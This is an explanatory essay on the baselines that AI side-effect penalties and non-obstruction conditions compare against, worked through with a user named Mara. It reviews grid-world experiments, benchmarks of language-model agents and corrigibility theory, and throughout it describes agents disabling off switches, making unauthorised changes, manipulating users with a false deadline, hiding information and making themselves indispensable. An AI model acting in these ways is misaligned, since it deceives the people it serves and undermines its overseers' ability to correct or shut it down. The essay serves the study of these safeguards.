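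*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows how far this baseline is from a duty to help. Its agent moves through a small simulated world where a person may be trapped in a vat, which the agent can smash to free them. With a one-sided stepwise penalty, the agent freed the person at most 0.3% of the time. In one layout, an agent without the penalty nearly always freed the person by accident, because the vat was in its way. The penalty measured losses to the agent's own options, and smashing a vat counted as a loss. A floor on the trapped person's chances would have permitted the rescue without requiring it.

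To get rescues, they added a second term, which raised the rescue rate above 99%. This term takes the difference between how well the trapped person could achieve random goals after the agent's action and after the agent did nothing, averaged over those goals. That difference is the improvement, V − b, so maximising it also maximises V. The agent's readiness to help came from this term, not from the ban on making things worse.

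With the inaction baseline, an AI that has never acted is also free to do nothing. Once it has acted, it may have a duty to repair what it did. If Mara's assistant has installed a filter, it must remove the filter before the friend phones. This positive duty is limited, since the assistant only has to bring her back to 80, not find her the best possible outcome. Most people would expect the same of a human assistant. A two-sided penalty adds a much less attractive duty to take back the help.

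However, the duty to repair can become a duty to maximise. If the assistant loses the only copy of Mara's draft and can no longer bring her grant score back to 40, an instruction to get as close as possible requires it to raise her score as high as it can. The same happened with Alice's last $5.

Long reliance on an assistant can have the same effect without any accident. Suppose Mara's assistant has written all her applications for two years. If it had done nothing, she would have learned to write them herself and could now expect 85. Instead, she can expect only 30 without its help. The inaction baseline sets her floor at 85, and taking over, which scores 90, may be the only option that reaches it. If it is, the ban permits only what a duty to maximise would permit, even though the baseline was "doing nothing" and the assistant has only ever helped her.

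The stepwise baseline has the opposite fault. Mara lost a little practice each time the assistant wrote an application for her. Rollouts might have included this loss, which would have counted against the assistant. If they didn't, the floor today is the 30 she can manage alone, so the assistant may stop helping her the night before a deadline.

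## What have experiments shown about the choice of baseline?

Researchers ran most of the experiments on baselines between 2018 and 2020, in *grid worlds*. These are small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time and learns by trial and error to collect a reward. The designers also keep a score, which the agent never sees, for whether the agent did its job without causing damage.

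### Three baselines on four boards

Krakovna and colleagues treated a penalty as two separate choices, a baseline and a way of measuring distance from it, and tried them in combination. They used three measures:

- *Unreachability* is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. It equals 1 − γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to get there, where γ is a discount factor, and 1 if it can't get there at all.
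- *Relative reachability* looks at every state of the board and averages how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline.
- *Attainable utility* averages the change in how well the agent could do on a range of goals.

They used the sushi restaurant and the vase on the conveyor belt, where the agent should leave the sushi alone and keep the rescued vase off the belt. On a third board, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable, so the agent should take the longer one. On the fourth, the run ends early unless the agent disables its off switch, which it should leave alone.

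The table lists the tests that each combination failed.

| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction (off switch not tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, permanent changes only | Box | Box | Box |
| Unreachability, delays count too | Box | Vase, box | Box |
| Relative reachability, permanent losses only | Sushi | Off switch | None |
| Relative reachability, losses and delays | Sushi | Vase, off switch | None |
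| Relative reachability, all changes | Sushi | Vase | None |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Sushi | Off switch, vase some of the time | None |
| Attainable utility, all changes | Sushi | Vase | None |

Krakovna and colleagues ran three tests. They left out the off switch because their method for calculating rollouts assumed that the same action always has the same result, which wasn't true on that board. Every measure failed at least one test when the baseline was the starting state or inaction. Relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three with the stepwise baseline.

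Unreachability failed the box test with every baseline. Whichever way it pushes the box, the agent ends up on the other side and can't restore the original layout, so both routes get the maximum penalty of 1. The same flaw explains why this measure passed the sushi test. The belt moves on whatever the agent does, so the starting state is always out of reach. The penalty therefore never changes, and the agent behaves as if there were none.

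An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the restaurant, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is taking the sushi. Adding a starting-state penalty based on relative reachability or attainable utility lowered the score to 0, so the safeguard itself caused the failure. A badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain this, because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each combination and kept whichever gave the best hidden score. This tuning also makes the successful results look slightly better than they should, since a real-world developer has no hidden score to tune against.

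### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues built their method, *attainable utility preservation*, around the stepwise baseline. The agent receives

**R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)**

where R is the reward for the task, s is the present state, a is an action and ∅ is doing nothing. Qᵢ is how well the agent could do on an extra goal i from then on if it first took that action, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Dividing by the total for doing nothing keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the goals.

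The formula takes the absolute value of the difference, so it penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because avoiding shutdown is a gain in ability, which a penalty on losses alone would not cover.

To see how this affects ordinary help, we can replace the agent's scores with Mara's. If the assistant does nothing, she scores 40 for the grant and 80 for the friendship, a total of 120. Blocking the call changes these scores by 35 and 70, so with λ at 0.67, the value used in the experiments, the assistant loses 0.67 × 105/120, or about 0.59. It loses 0.08 for answering her questions and 0.11 for the false deadline, so the penalty for the lie is only 0.03 larger than the penalty for the help.

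Turner and colleagues tested the method on five boards, each with a different possible side effect. The agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person pacing back and forth, disable its off switch, rescue a vase and then put it back on the belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. It earned 1 point for completing the task and lost 2 points from its hidden score for causing the side effect. The method used 30 random extra goals. They then changed one part of the design at a time.

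| Agent | Boards it failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |
| Starting-state baseline | Off switch, pallet |
| Inaction baseline | Vase |
| Stepwise baseline, losses only | Off switch |
| Stepwise baseline, all changes, no rollouts | Off switch |
| Stepwise baseline, all changes, with rollouts | None |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline, losses only) | Off switch, vase |

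The two sets of experiments gave consistent results on interference and offsetting, but not on the off switch. The starting-state agents of Krakovna and colleagues left the switch alone, while those of Turner and colleagues disabled it unless the weight λ was above 1. The difference may arise because Turner and colleagues ran this comparison with λ at 0.67, whereas Krakovna and colleagues picked the best weight for each board.

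The weight λ also has an upper limit. On most of the boards, reaching the goal ends the run, so the agent can no longer pursue any of its extra goals. The penalty fraction is then 1, and the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing. This reward is 0.33 when λ is 0.67, but it is negative when λ is above 1, so the agent does better by never finishing.

More surprisingly, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. If that held for people, a developer could protect Mara without listing everything she might want. But this seems more likely to hold for pushing crates than for telling lies. A crate stuck in a corner interferes with many goals, while the false deadline halves Mara's chances with the grant without affecting her chances of helping her friend.

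### SafeLife and chance

The boards described so far have only a few dozen states, and most of their side effects happen immediately. *SafeLife 1.0*, by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, uses a much larger world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square is alive or dead and its neighbours determine whether it stays that way. The agent earns points for making or removing patterns. It should leave the fragile green patterns nearby intact, and some boards also have "spawners" that keep producing yellow cells at random.

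Comparing two single futures makes little sense in a sensitive environment like this one, because near a spawner even two runs without any agent would differ. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore let the world run for another 1,000 steps after the agent finishes and record how often each square contains each type of cell. They do the same for a world in which the agent never acted. The side-effect score is the *earth-mover distance* between the two records, which is roughly how much cell density one would have to shift, and how far, to turn one record into the other. A square that is yellow in 300 states with the agent and 310 without it adds almost nothing to the score.

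This score uses inaction as its baseline, but the agents trained with a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. Wainwright and Eckersley chose the simpler penalty partly because an inaction baseline would have required giving the agent a full simulation of its world. The results below are for removing patterns on boards with spawners. All except the number of steps are fractions of the maximum.

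| Penalty weight | Task completed | Damage to green patterns | Change to yellow patterns | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 131 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 988 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 998 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1,001 |

The 0.09 in the first row is about what chance alone produces. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the agent did slightly less damage to the green patterns but destroyed new yellow ones as they appeared, to return the board to its starting state. It interfered in this way even though nobody had designed the environment to provoke interference. This didn't happen when the task was to create patterns on boards with spawners, where weights of 0.5 and 1 left the yellow score at about 0.1. On boards without spawners, a weight of 1 cut green damage from 0.35 to 0.21 in the creation task and from 0.27 to 0.19 in the removal task.

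*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, with doing nothing at each step as the baseline and a single extra goal that the system generated for itself. On boards with spawners, the agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty. An agent penalised for departing from the starting state usually earned no reward and wandered about.

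On three sets of boards without spawners, the starting-state agent always earned less than the attainable utility agent, but it caused fewer side effects on two of them. That makes sense, because where nothing changes by itself, the starting state is also what inaction would produce. But some of the difference could be due to the measure rather than the baseline, because one agent's penalty counted changed cells and the other's measured lost and gained abilities.

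### Rewarding an agent for what it could still do

The experiment closest to the question of when a ban becomes a duty to maximise comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Their idea is that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. A broken vase is no use for flowers. So they paid the agent a bonus for keeping future tasks possible, in proportion to the average of

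**Vᵢ = γⁿ**

over all possible tasks i, where n is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i from its present position. A task that has become impossible scores 0.

In the sushi restaurant, this bonus made the agent interfere. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, no future task can involve it, so the agent took it off the belt. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues added a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing, and ran it in parallel from the start. If an agent following that policy would need n′ steps to complete the task, the bonus becomes

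**min(γⁿ, γⁿ′)**

as long as actions have predictable results. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent could use the sushi in two steps if it grabbed it. The original bonus for that task is 0.81. By default the customer eats the sushi, so γⁿ′ is 0, and the new bonus is 0 whether or not the agent grabs it.

If V is γⁿ and b is γⁿ′, the original bonus rewards every increase in V, while the new one rewards increases only up to b. Since min(V, b) equals b minus the shortfall, max(0, b − V), the new bonus gives the agent the same incentives as a penalty on the shortfall. The two agents therefore differ almost exactly as a maximiser differs from an agent that tries to stay above a floor.

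The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per run. The exact agents calculated the bonus precisely, and the others used a neural network to estimate it. The vase here is in the agent's way, with no conveyor belt. In the last test, the agent collects two coins without trapping boxes against walls.

| Agent | Sushi taken | Vase | Box | Boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
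| Bonus without a baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus with a baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus without a baseline, estimated | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Bonus with a baseline, estimated | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Capping the bonus at the baseline removed nearly all the interference and did not change the other side effects. This is good evidence that an agent can protect possibilities up to a baseline without being driven to control everything that affects them. But the possibilities in this experiment were the agent's own. An agent that maximised what the customer could do would have had no reason to take the sushi away, though it might well have interfered with something else on the customer's behalf.

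Krakovna and colleagues also proved that with this cap, doing nothing earns the highest possible bonus if the world is predictable. This is harder to achieve when chance is involved. In their example, a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should let the person break the vase when that was going to happen, and should not break it otherwise. To do this, the agent would need to compare its effects with what would have happened on that particular occasion, not with an average. In a simulation, researchers can make this comparison by replaying the same random numbers, but it is unclear how anyone could make it elsewhere.

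SafeLife instead averages over chance events. Averaging seems right for yellow cells, since nobody cares where each one lands, but wrong for Mara's friend, who either will phone tonight or won't. A floor for people would probably have to average over some chance events but not others, and somebody would have to decide which.

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had also given up the stepwise baseline they once favoured, for the reason given in Krakovna's post. None of the boards in the new paper tested whether an agent closes a door it has opened or offsets its good work, so the change is based on argument rather than experimental results.

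### Tests since then

Later researchers have mostly adopted a baseline from this work. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* discusses all three baselines and adopts the stepwise one without testing the others. Its agent shows some restraint. On one board it takes a longer route to the trapped person, because smashing the vat from the nearer side would also break an empty one. But the person never moves and the vats change only when the agent smashes them, so this experiment could not have shown whether the agent interferes with changes it did not cause.

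Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, also apply the method to language-model agents. They penalise actions that several weaker overseers judge to depart from a fixed cautious action, such as deferring to a human.

Most recent tests of such agents avoid the choice of baseline by specifying what counts as damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user had authorised. In 15.2% of runs, the model made a change that wasn't on the list. When a request was ambiguous, for example because two emails matched the description, the models were supposed to ask, but they went ahead 38.8% of the time.

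*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has a fixed test for a particular harm in each of 150 coding tasks. In one task, a script has to merge two files without adding the same text again when run twice. An agent managed this by emptying the second file, which nobody had asked it to touch. Leading agents completed 95.1% of the tasks, but only 37.0% without causing the harm. Everyday work shouldn't be expected to show the same rate of harm, because Chen and colleagues searched for tasks in which an agent had already succeeded and caused harm. *RLVP* (2026) also specifies what to avoid in advance, penalising agents in training for breaking listed rules, such as a requirement to check a precondition before acting. This cut harmful actions roughly sixfold on one benchmark. *HarvestBench* (2026) likewise defines the harm in advance, as killing an animal, and measures what a model will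 give up to avoid it.

A list of authorised changes is like the contract that gave Mara a floor. The list works well for files and calendars, where one can check every change against it, but it would help less against manipulation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* counts only changes to stored data, so it would record no violation if an assistant told Mara a false deadline in conversation but changed nothing in her calendar.

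Nobody seems to have published a comparison of baselines on language-model agents. The experiments that do compare baselines use simulated people. The Google DeepMind studies of manipulation had real participants, but they compared a model with a control group, not one baseline with another.

### What a "do nothing" button leaves out

In a grid world, "do nothing" is an action the agent can take, and a perfect simulator can show what would follow. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that in many settings it isn't obvious what the baseline policy should be, and they leave the choice to future work. The experiments therefore show what happens once someone has defined inaction, but they provide no evidence about which definition to use for an assistant that silences a phone every night.

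The simulated people are also very simple. They walk back and forth, wait for sushi or sit in a vat, and none of them believes anything the agent tells them or changes plans because of it, so the agent can obstruct them but can't deceive them. The sushi and pallet tests are therefore decent evidence that a starting-state baseline makes an agent block other people's actions, but no result on these boards shows whether any baseline would forbid the false deadline.

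Passing every test is only limited evidence that a baseline is sound, because the designers built each board to reveal a fault they already knew about. Krakovna and colleagues called avoiding these faults a "bare minimum" in 2018. The stepwise baseline with rollouts passed all five of Turner's boards but still gives a driver no reason to brake for the pedestrian at the red light. Researchers found that fault by thinking through an example rather than by running an agent.

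Doing nothing can have effects even when the environment has an explicit action for it. In SafeLife, cells next to the agent neither come to life nor die, so the agent can disturb a moving pattern just by standing beside it.

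## What if the comparison is with a world in which the AI was never switched on?

The *absence baseline* is the world as it would be if nobody had ever deployed the AI, including whatever people would have done instead. It differs from a world in which the AI is present but idle, because people may count on an assistant even when it does nothing. Mara may leave her phone on because she expects the assistant to screen her calls, and she may spend ten minutes waiting for an answer that never comes. If she had never had this assistant, she might have turned the phone off herself, asked her sister for advice or subscribed to another company's assistant.

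Turner's condition of non-obstruction, from 2020, uses this baseline. Turner imagines a game in which a person moves first, by switching an AI on or leaving it off. S is a set of goals the person might have, and P is one of them. The *human policy function*, pol(P), gives the plan this particular person would follow if P were their goal. The AI is non-obstructive for the set S if

**V_P(on, pol(P)) ≥ V_P(off, pol(P)) for every goal P in S**

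where V_P is the payoff the person can expect for goal P. This is the floor rule, with b set for each goal to what the person could attain without the AI.

In Turner's smallest example, a person who leaves the AI off can choose between donuts and dogs. If they switch it on, the AI chooses pancakes, donuts or dogs, and the person has no further say. Whatever the AI picks, it obstructs some goal. Pancakes are worse for anyone who prefers donuts or dogs, donuts for anyone who prefers dogs, and dogs for anyone who prefers donuts.

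This happens because the AI has a single plan and doesn't know the person's goal, whereas the person's own choices depend on that goal. An AI that added pancakes to the menu and let the person order would obstruct nobody. So to be non-obstructive for a wide set of goals, an AI usually has to leave people a good deal of control. Turner thinks calculators are non-obstructive in this way. An AI dictator that served the values people started with would obstruct most other goals they might have.

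Turner adds some qualifications. The set should exclude silly goals, such as the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI, which every AI obstructs. The payoffs should cover a reasonable period, perhaps a year. A tiny loss shouldn't count. Strictly, the condition should hold at every later point in the game as well as at the start.

### The ban and the duty on one scale

Turner also names the positions above and below non-obstruction for a single goal. The table applies them to Mara's grant, assuming her evening would go the same way with no assistant as with an idle one.

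| Turner's term | Condition | What the assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Maximally aligned | V(on) is the highest any AI policy could give | Take over (90) |
| Aligned | V(on) is above V(off) | Answer questions (55), block the call (75) or take over (90) |
| Non-obstructive | V(on) is at or above V(off) | Any of these, or nothing (40) |
| Unaligned | V(on) is below V(off) | Invent a deadline (20) |
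| Maximally unaligned | V(on) is the lowest any AI policy could give | Invent a deadline (20) |

The ban and the maximising duty therefore measure the same thing and differ only in how much of it they require.

For the friendship, V(off) is 80, and no action scores higher. Non-obstruction and maximal alignment then permit the same actions, so this part of the ban has collapsed in the defined sense. A duty to maximise is objectionable when the AI has to steer somebody to fulfil it, but Mara has no reason to complain here, because the AI can fulfil it by doing nothing.

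With both goals in the set, the floors are 40 and 80, so the assistant may only answer questions or do nothing. This is close to what most people would want from a ban on manipulation. Adding goals to the set can only remove permitted actions, so a wide set makes it harder for an AI to override people for the sake of one goal. A wide set still permits the lie that motivates Mara instead of panicking her, unless it includes a goal such as knowing the real deadline.

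### What Mara would have done instead

Suppose that, without an assistant, Mara would have managed her own phone. If she put the grant first, she would turn it off and could expect 75, the same as when the assistant blocks the call. If she put her friend first, she would leave it on and could expect 80. The floors are then 75 and 80, and none of the assistant's five actions reaches both.

Even doing nothing breaks this ban, which could not happen under the stepwise baseline. Mara left her phone on only because she thought the assistant would screen her calls, so she has lost 35 points on the grant because of its presence. Blocking the call doesn't fix this, because the assistant blocks it whatever she wants, whereas she would have turned the phone off only if she cared more about the grant. A sixth action could meet both floors: the assistant could tell her early in the evening that it doesn't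 screen calls, and she would then do what she would have done without it. The ban therefore creates a duty to act here, but the duty is to let her make the decision herself.

Now suppose Mara would otherwise have used a rival assistant, which holds each call until she reaches the end of a page and then puts it through. With the rival, she could expect 70 for the grant and 60 for the friendship. If only the grant counts, her present assistant has to block the call or take over. If both goals count, none of its options is good enough.

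| Without the assistant, Mara would have | Floors (grant, friendship) | Allowed if only the grant counts | Allowed if both count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried on as with an idle assistant | 40, 80 | Everything except the false deadline | Do nothing, answer questions |
| Managed her own phone | 75, 80 | Block the call, take over | None of the five |
| Used the rival | 70, 60 | Block the call, take over | None of the five |
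| Used a rival that invents deadlines | 20, 80 | Everything | Do nothing, answer questions, invent a deadline |

A competitor's product can therefore turn the ban into a duty to steer, or make lying permissible, even though nothing about Mara or her assistant has changed. Turner notices an extreme form of the second possibility, in which an AI that destroys people doesn't count as obstructive because another AI would have destroyed them if the first had never been switched on.

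The assistant could try to comply by telling Mara to switch to the rival, if there is still time. But the rival would also fail the test if the present assistant were the alternative. An assistant that answers questions gives her 55 and 80, and the rival's 60 for the friendship is below that 80. Each product obstructs her compared with the other, so the rule doesn't help Mara choose between them.

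### An absent AI that comes back

One commenter on Turner's proposal pointed out that people whose AI fails to start tend to try again. If Mara's assistant crashed on opening, she would restart it or install a fresh copy. The world without this copy would then contain another that behaves the same way, so V(off) equals V(on), and the assistant meets the standard whatever it does because its own behaviour sets that standard. If both copies invent deadlines, the floor for the grant is 20 and the lie is allowed. If both take over, the floor is 90 and the assistant has to take over.

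The commenter imagined this continuing through several hundred failed restarts, until only people who enjoy rebooting computers were still trying. The AI would then pay special attention to their goals. The commenter admitted that this might be complete nonsense. However, the simple version with one identical copy seems realistic for software that millions of people use.

Turner replied that the baseline should be read reasonably, as what people could achieve by their own efforts over a limited time, such as a month. This rules out the identical copy and presumably the rival. It is probably the best repair available, but it changes what the baseline means. If Mara cancelled the rival to buy this assistant, she has lost the rival's help, and a comparison with her own unaided efforts leaves out that loss.

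Turner's comparison with a world without the AI can also miss damage that many systems do together. In one example, companies switch on a series of AIs that try to make people click on things, and each leaves people slightly less able to pursue their own goals. By the time a weak but well-meaning AI arrives, people are badly off with or without it, so it counts as non-obstructive even though they had much more control before the first system appeared. Turner concludes that the baseline should be a sensible earlier state of affairs, such as the early 21st century.

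That would bring back the main fault of the status quo baseline. Suppose Mara could have expected 70 for the grant in 2005, and distracting apps have since reduced this to 50. A modest assistant that raises it to 55 has done nothing but help her. Compared with 2005, though, she is still 15 points short, and the assistant would have to silence her apps to make up the difference.

### Collman's objection

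Joe Collman, another AI safety researcher, argued in a reply that non-obstruction isn't what people should want. Under Turner's inequality, an AI can make an improvement only if it lowers no goal's score. The AI could add 1 point to one goal and leave the others unchanged, but it couldn't take 1 point from one goal to add 10 to every other goal. Collman thinks building an AI that prefers the first change to the second is likely to cause trouble.

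This matters most when V(off) is much higher for some goals than for others. Collman expects it to be, because people without a particular AI will probably have other powerful tools and may use them to pursue the wrong goal. In his example, people accidentally commit the world to being a paradise for lovers of 1980s hairstyles. Without the AI, this goal would do extremely well and most others badly. A non-obstructive AI has to match that result for the hairstyle goal, so it must not warn people of their mistake, because they would then change course and the hairstyle goal would do worse. Collman argues that the AI might even have to lock in the result early, before people noticed and wanted to stop it.

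He also gives an example in which the AI must withhold useful information. Suppose people can't yet tell whether they want P or Q, and their present plan is excellent for Q but only 40% as good for P. The AI knows another plan that is 99% as good for Q and much better for P. Anyone unsure of their goal would want to hear about it. But if people would adopt the plan after hearing about it, those who turned out to want Q would lose 1%, so the AI may not tell them.

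The same could happen to Mara. Suppose the assistant knows that her friend is in hospital. Telling her would raise her friendship score from 80 to 95, but it would also distract her a little and lower her grant score from 40 to 39.5. If the floors are 80 for friendship and 40 for the grant, a rule meant to prevent manipulation would make the assistant hide the news from her.

Turner agreed that this was a problem and suggested a margin. The AI would have to leave people at least 98% of what they could attain without it, for every goal. Mara's floors then become 39.2 and 78.4, and the assistant may tell her about the hospital. Collman accepted that this would deal with the likely cases, and said he would like a way to calculate the size of the margin. If the news lowered what Mara could attain by 5 points, the rule would still require silence. The margin also worsens the problem of many systems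 if each is compared with a world that contains the others. Thirty-five systems that each took the full 2% would together leave Mara with slightly less than half of what she started with.

The two of them disagreed more about how uneven people's prospects are. Turner pointed out that V(off) is how well people could do at each goal if they tried their hardest at it, not the value of the single outcome they would end up with. People are better at some things than at others, but Turner doubted the differences are extreme. Turner also argued that an AI can help with opposite goals at once, for example by giving people money and shutting itself off.

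Collman replied that this works only if people are competent at whatever they try. Money makes things worse for someone whose software has a bug that makes it pursue the opposite of what they want. And if the calculation assumes competent people, an AI can put real ones "on a knife-edge between chasms" and blame them for falling. Collman briefly considered comparing the AI with people who know everything it knows, which would remove its reason to hide information. But he decided this has the same flaw, because it assumes people who don't exist. It would also raise the standard the AI had to meet as it learned more. If Mara knew as much as her assistant about writing applications, she might score 85 alone, and the assistant would have to take over to match that.

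Collman described a further problem with using a world without powerful AI as the baseline, in reply to another commenter. Suppose an AI, X, has to do better than that baseline. X lets somebody build another AI, Y, which serves a narrow set of goals, because even Y's results are better than the baseline. Y then locks in its results. Switching X off at that point would leave them in place, so if X has to remain non-obstructive from moment to moment, it must defend Y's results or shut down, even if it could reverse them.

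Turner's broadest reply was that non-obstruction isn't a plan for building an AI, just as Kepler's laws aren't a plan for reaching the moon. That seems a fair defence of Turner's post. But anyone writing an actual ban has to treat the inequality as a constraint, and Collman's objections hold against that use.

### Watching and obeying

Turner defined non-obstruction to explain why people want AI systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that the AI lets people correct it and doesn't manipulate them. The researcher Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt (2023) turned his suggestion into a theorem in *Human Control*.

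In the paper's model, the AI acts, the person decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the AI acts again. The paper defines three properties.

- *Obedience*: if the person asks the AI to shut down, it is certain to do so.
- *Vigilance*: the person asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the AI continue would be worse for them. They may also ask when there is no need.
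- *Caution*: shutting the AI down leaves the person with an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral level.

An AI *ensures* vigilance if its behaviour is certain to leave the person vigilant. If it silently blocked Mara's call, she would have no way to know that she should switch it off.

An AI is called non-obstructive if the person does at least as well as they would if the AI shut down, and if this stays true when the person's goals change and their behaviour changes with them. The theorem states that an AI is non-obstructive under every such change that leaves the person vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

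Obedience and vigilance are enough even if Mara's assistant is unreliable. On half of her evenings, it answers questions, and she can expect 55 if she leaves it on. On the other half, it is about to panic her with a false deadline, and she can expect only 20 if she leaves it on. Shutting it down gives her 40 on any evening. If she is vigilant and the assistant obeys, she shuts it down on the bad evenings and averages 47.5. If she can't tell which evenings are bad and so always leaves it on, she averages 37.5, less than she would get with no help. A vigilant person with an obedient assistant shuts it down whenever she would otherwise expect less than shutdown gives her, so her average can't fall below the shutdown level.

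The proof in the other direction uses an extreme goal. Suppose an assistant ignores one shutdown request in a thousand. Someone who loses a million points each time it ignores them loses an average of 1,000 points per request, far more than any ordinary help is worth. Carey and Everitt can make the loss as large as they like, so any rate of disobedience, however low, can outweigh the help. They treat lapses in vigilance similarly. But if all the protected goals are scored from 0 to 100, a person loses at most 0.1 points per request on average, and a little useful help could make up for that. The theorem therefore supports strict obedience only for people who want an AI to be non-obstructive for extreme goals too.

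Their running example is a chatbot that tries to keep people talking. One version manipulates the user's request, then does the opposite of what the user asks. Because it has worked out what the user really wants, it still shuts down whenever it should. A rule that protected only the user's actual goal would allow this, although it is fairly pure paternalism. But for a user whose goal is simply that the chatbot obeys, this version scores −1, compared with 0 for shutdown, so it is obstructive. Non-obstruction can therefore rule out a manipulator that gives people what they want, provided that the protected goals include being obeyed. Each goal has its own floor, so nobody has to weigh obedience against a pleasant conversation.

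This baseline does not create a duty to maximise the person's goals. An AI that always shuts itself down leaves the person at the baseline, so it is non-obstructive but useless.

The baseline in this theorem is a world in which the AI shuts down after its first action, not one in which it never existed. Suppose Mara's assistant begins by moving her only draft into a format that no other program can open. If she then shuts it down, her grant score is 0. The false deadline leaves her at 20, which is above that floor, so it passes. Carey and Everitt call this making oneself indispensable, and add caution to prevent it. If the baseline were a world without the AI, she would still have her draft and the floor would still be 40.

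They also admit that an AI with all three properties can manipulate people about anything other than shutdown, as long as it also does enough good. For example, it could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Vigilant people would leave it running because on balance it is worth having.

The theorem is hard to put into practice because vigilance and caution depend on what is really good for the person. A developer who knew that could program the AI to pursue it directly. The three existing algorithms that Carey and Everitt examined guarantee the required properties only under strong assumptions. Their own algorithm maximises a task reward with obedience, vigilance and caution as fixed constraints, but the AI has to understand all three concepts. They suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the user. Even shutdown is hard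 to define for an AI that runs an electricity network, where simply switching it off could be dangerous.

Later researchers have also kept the task separate from the limits on it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five strictly ranked objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having a low impact and, last, doing its task. Because truthfulness is a separate objective, this agent has a reason not to tell Mara the motivating lie, even though the lie would raise her grant score and wouldn't harm her friendship.

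*Corrigibility Transformation* uses a comparison with an imagined world to make AI systems accept changes to their goals. Its method scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected every update, so the AI gains nothing by resisting one. In navigation puzzles and coding tests with language models, systems using this method accepted shutdown and new goals, and still performed well when no update came. The method protects people's ability to correct an AI, which is narrower than protecting everything they might want to do.

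### Letting the user do it

In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for AI systems, proposed the *Hippocratic principle*, which says that an AI should not make things worse, as its users would judge it, than if it let them handle things on their own. Kosoy argues that somebody who has a Hippocratic AI can either run it or keep looking for a better design, and that the principle guarantees running it is at least as good.

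The AI considers many hypotheses about the world, each of which includes what the user values and what the user would do unaided. Simplified, the condition is

**average over hypotheses of max(0, V(user alone) − V(AI)) ≤ ε**

where ε is a small allowance for error, and the condition has to hold whenever somebody checks the results. It counts only shortfalls, and it counts them separately for each hypothesis, so a large gain if the user wants one thing can't cancel a loss if they want another.

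Suppose the assistant thinks Mara is equally likely to put the grant or her friend first, and that on her own she would score 40 or 80.

| The assistant's action | Change if the grant comes first | Change if the friend comes first | Average change | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers questions | +15 | 0 | +7.5 | 0 |
| Blocks the call | +35 | −70 | −17.5 | 35 |
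| Takes over | +50 | −70 | −10 | 35 |
| Invents a deadline | −20 | 0 | −10 | 10 |

If ε is 1, the assistant may do nothing or answer questions, as it may when Turner's condition protects both goals at 40 and 80. Kosoy described a Hippocratic AI as one that is non-obstructive at every moment for the goals and beliefs the user could plausibly have. In Turner's version, a shortfall on any goal in the set is enough to fail the condition, while Kosoy's version gives each hypothesis a weight. Weighting handles some of Collman's cases, since a tiny loss for an unlikely goal no longer blocks a large improvement. But adding up shortfalls in different goals requires a common scale for the grant and the friendship, which Turner's separate floors do not require.

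In Kosoy's setting, the AI and the user also share one set of controls, such as a keyboard, and at each step the AI can act or hand over to the user. It can always comply by handing over, so the condition never forces it to steer. This removes the difficulty with the rival assistant, because if Mara would use her keyboard to subscribe to the rival, her present assistant can match that result by letting her do so.

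The Hippocratic condition does not make the AI useful, so Kosoy adds a separate objective. The AI maximises its estimate of the user's utility, subject to that condition. Kosoy sketches an algorithm to show that such an AI could do better than the user alone. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* explains the algorithm in plain language.

The user regularly reports how likely they are to succeed or fail, and how soon, if they go on without help. Suppose they report a 1% chance of failing within the next hour. The AI draws five samples from what the user might do in that hour and picks the one that seems most promising. It doesn't search for the action that will produce the most optimistic report, because that action might fool the user. If the user had a 1% chance of doing something disastrous, the chance of it happening is now at most 5%. In the other 95% of cases, the AI probably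 does better than the user would have done. The AI takes over for the hour only if the likely gain outweighs the extra risk, then asks for a new report and repeats the process.

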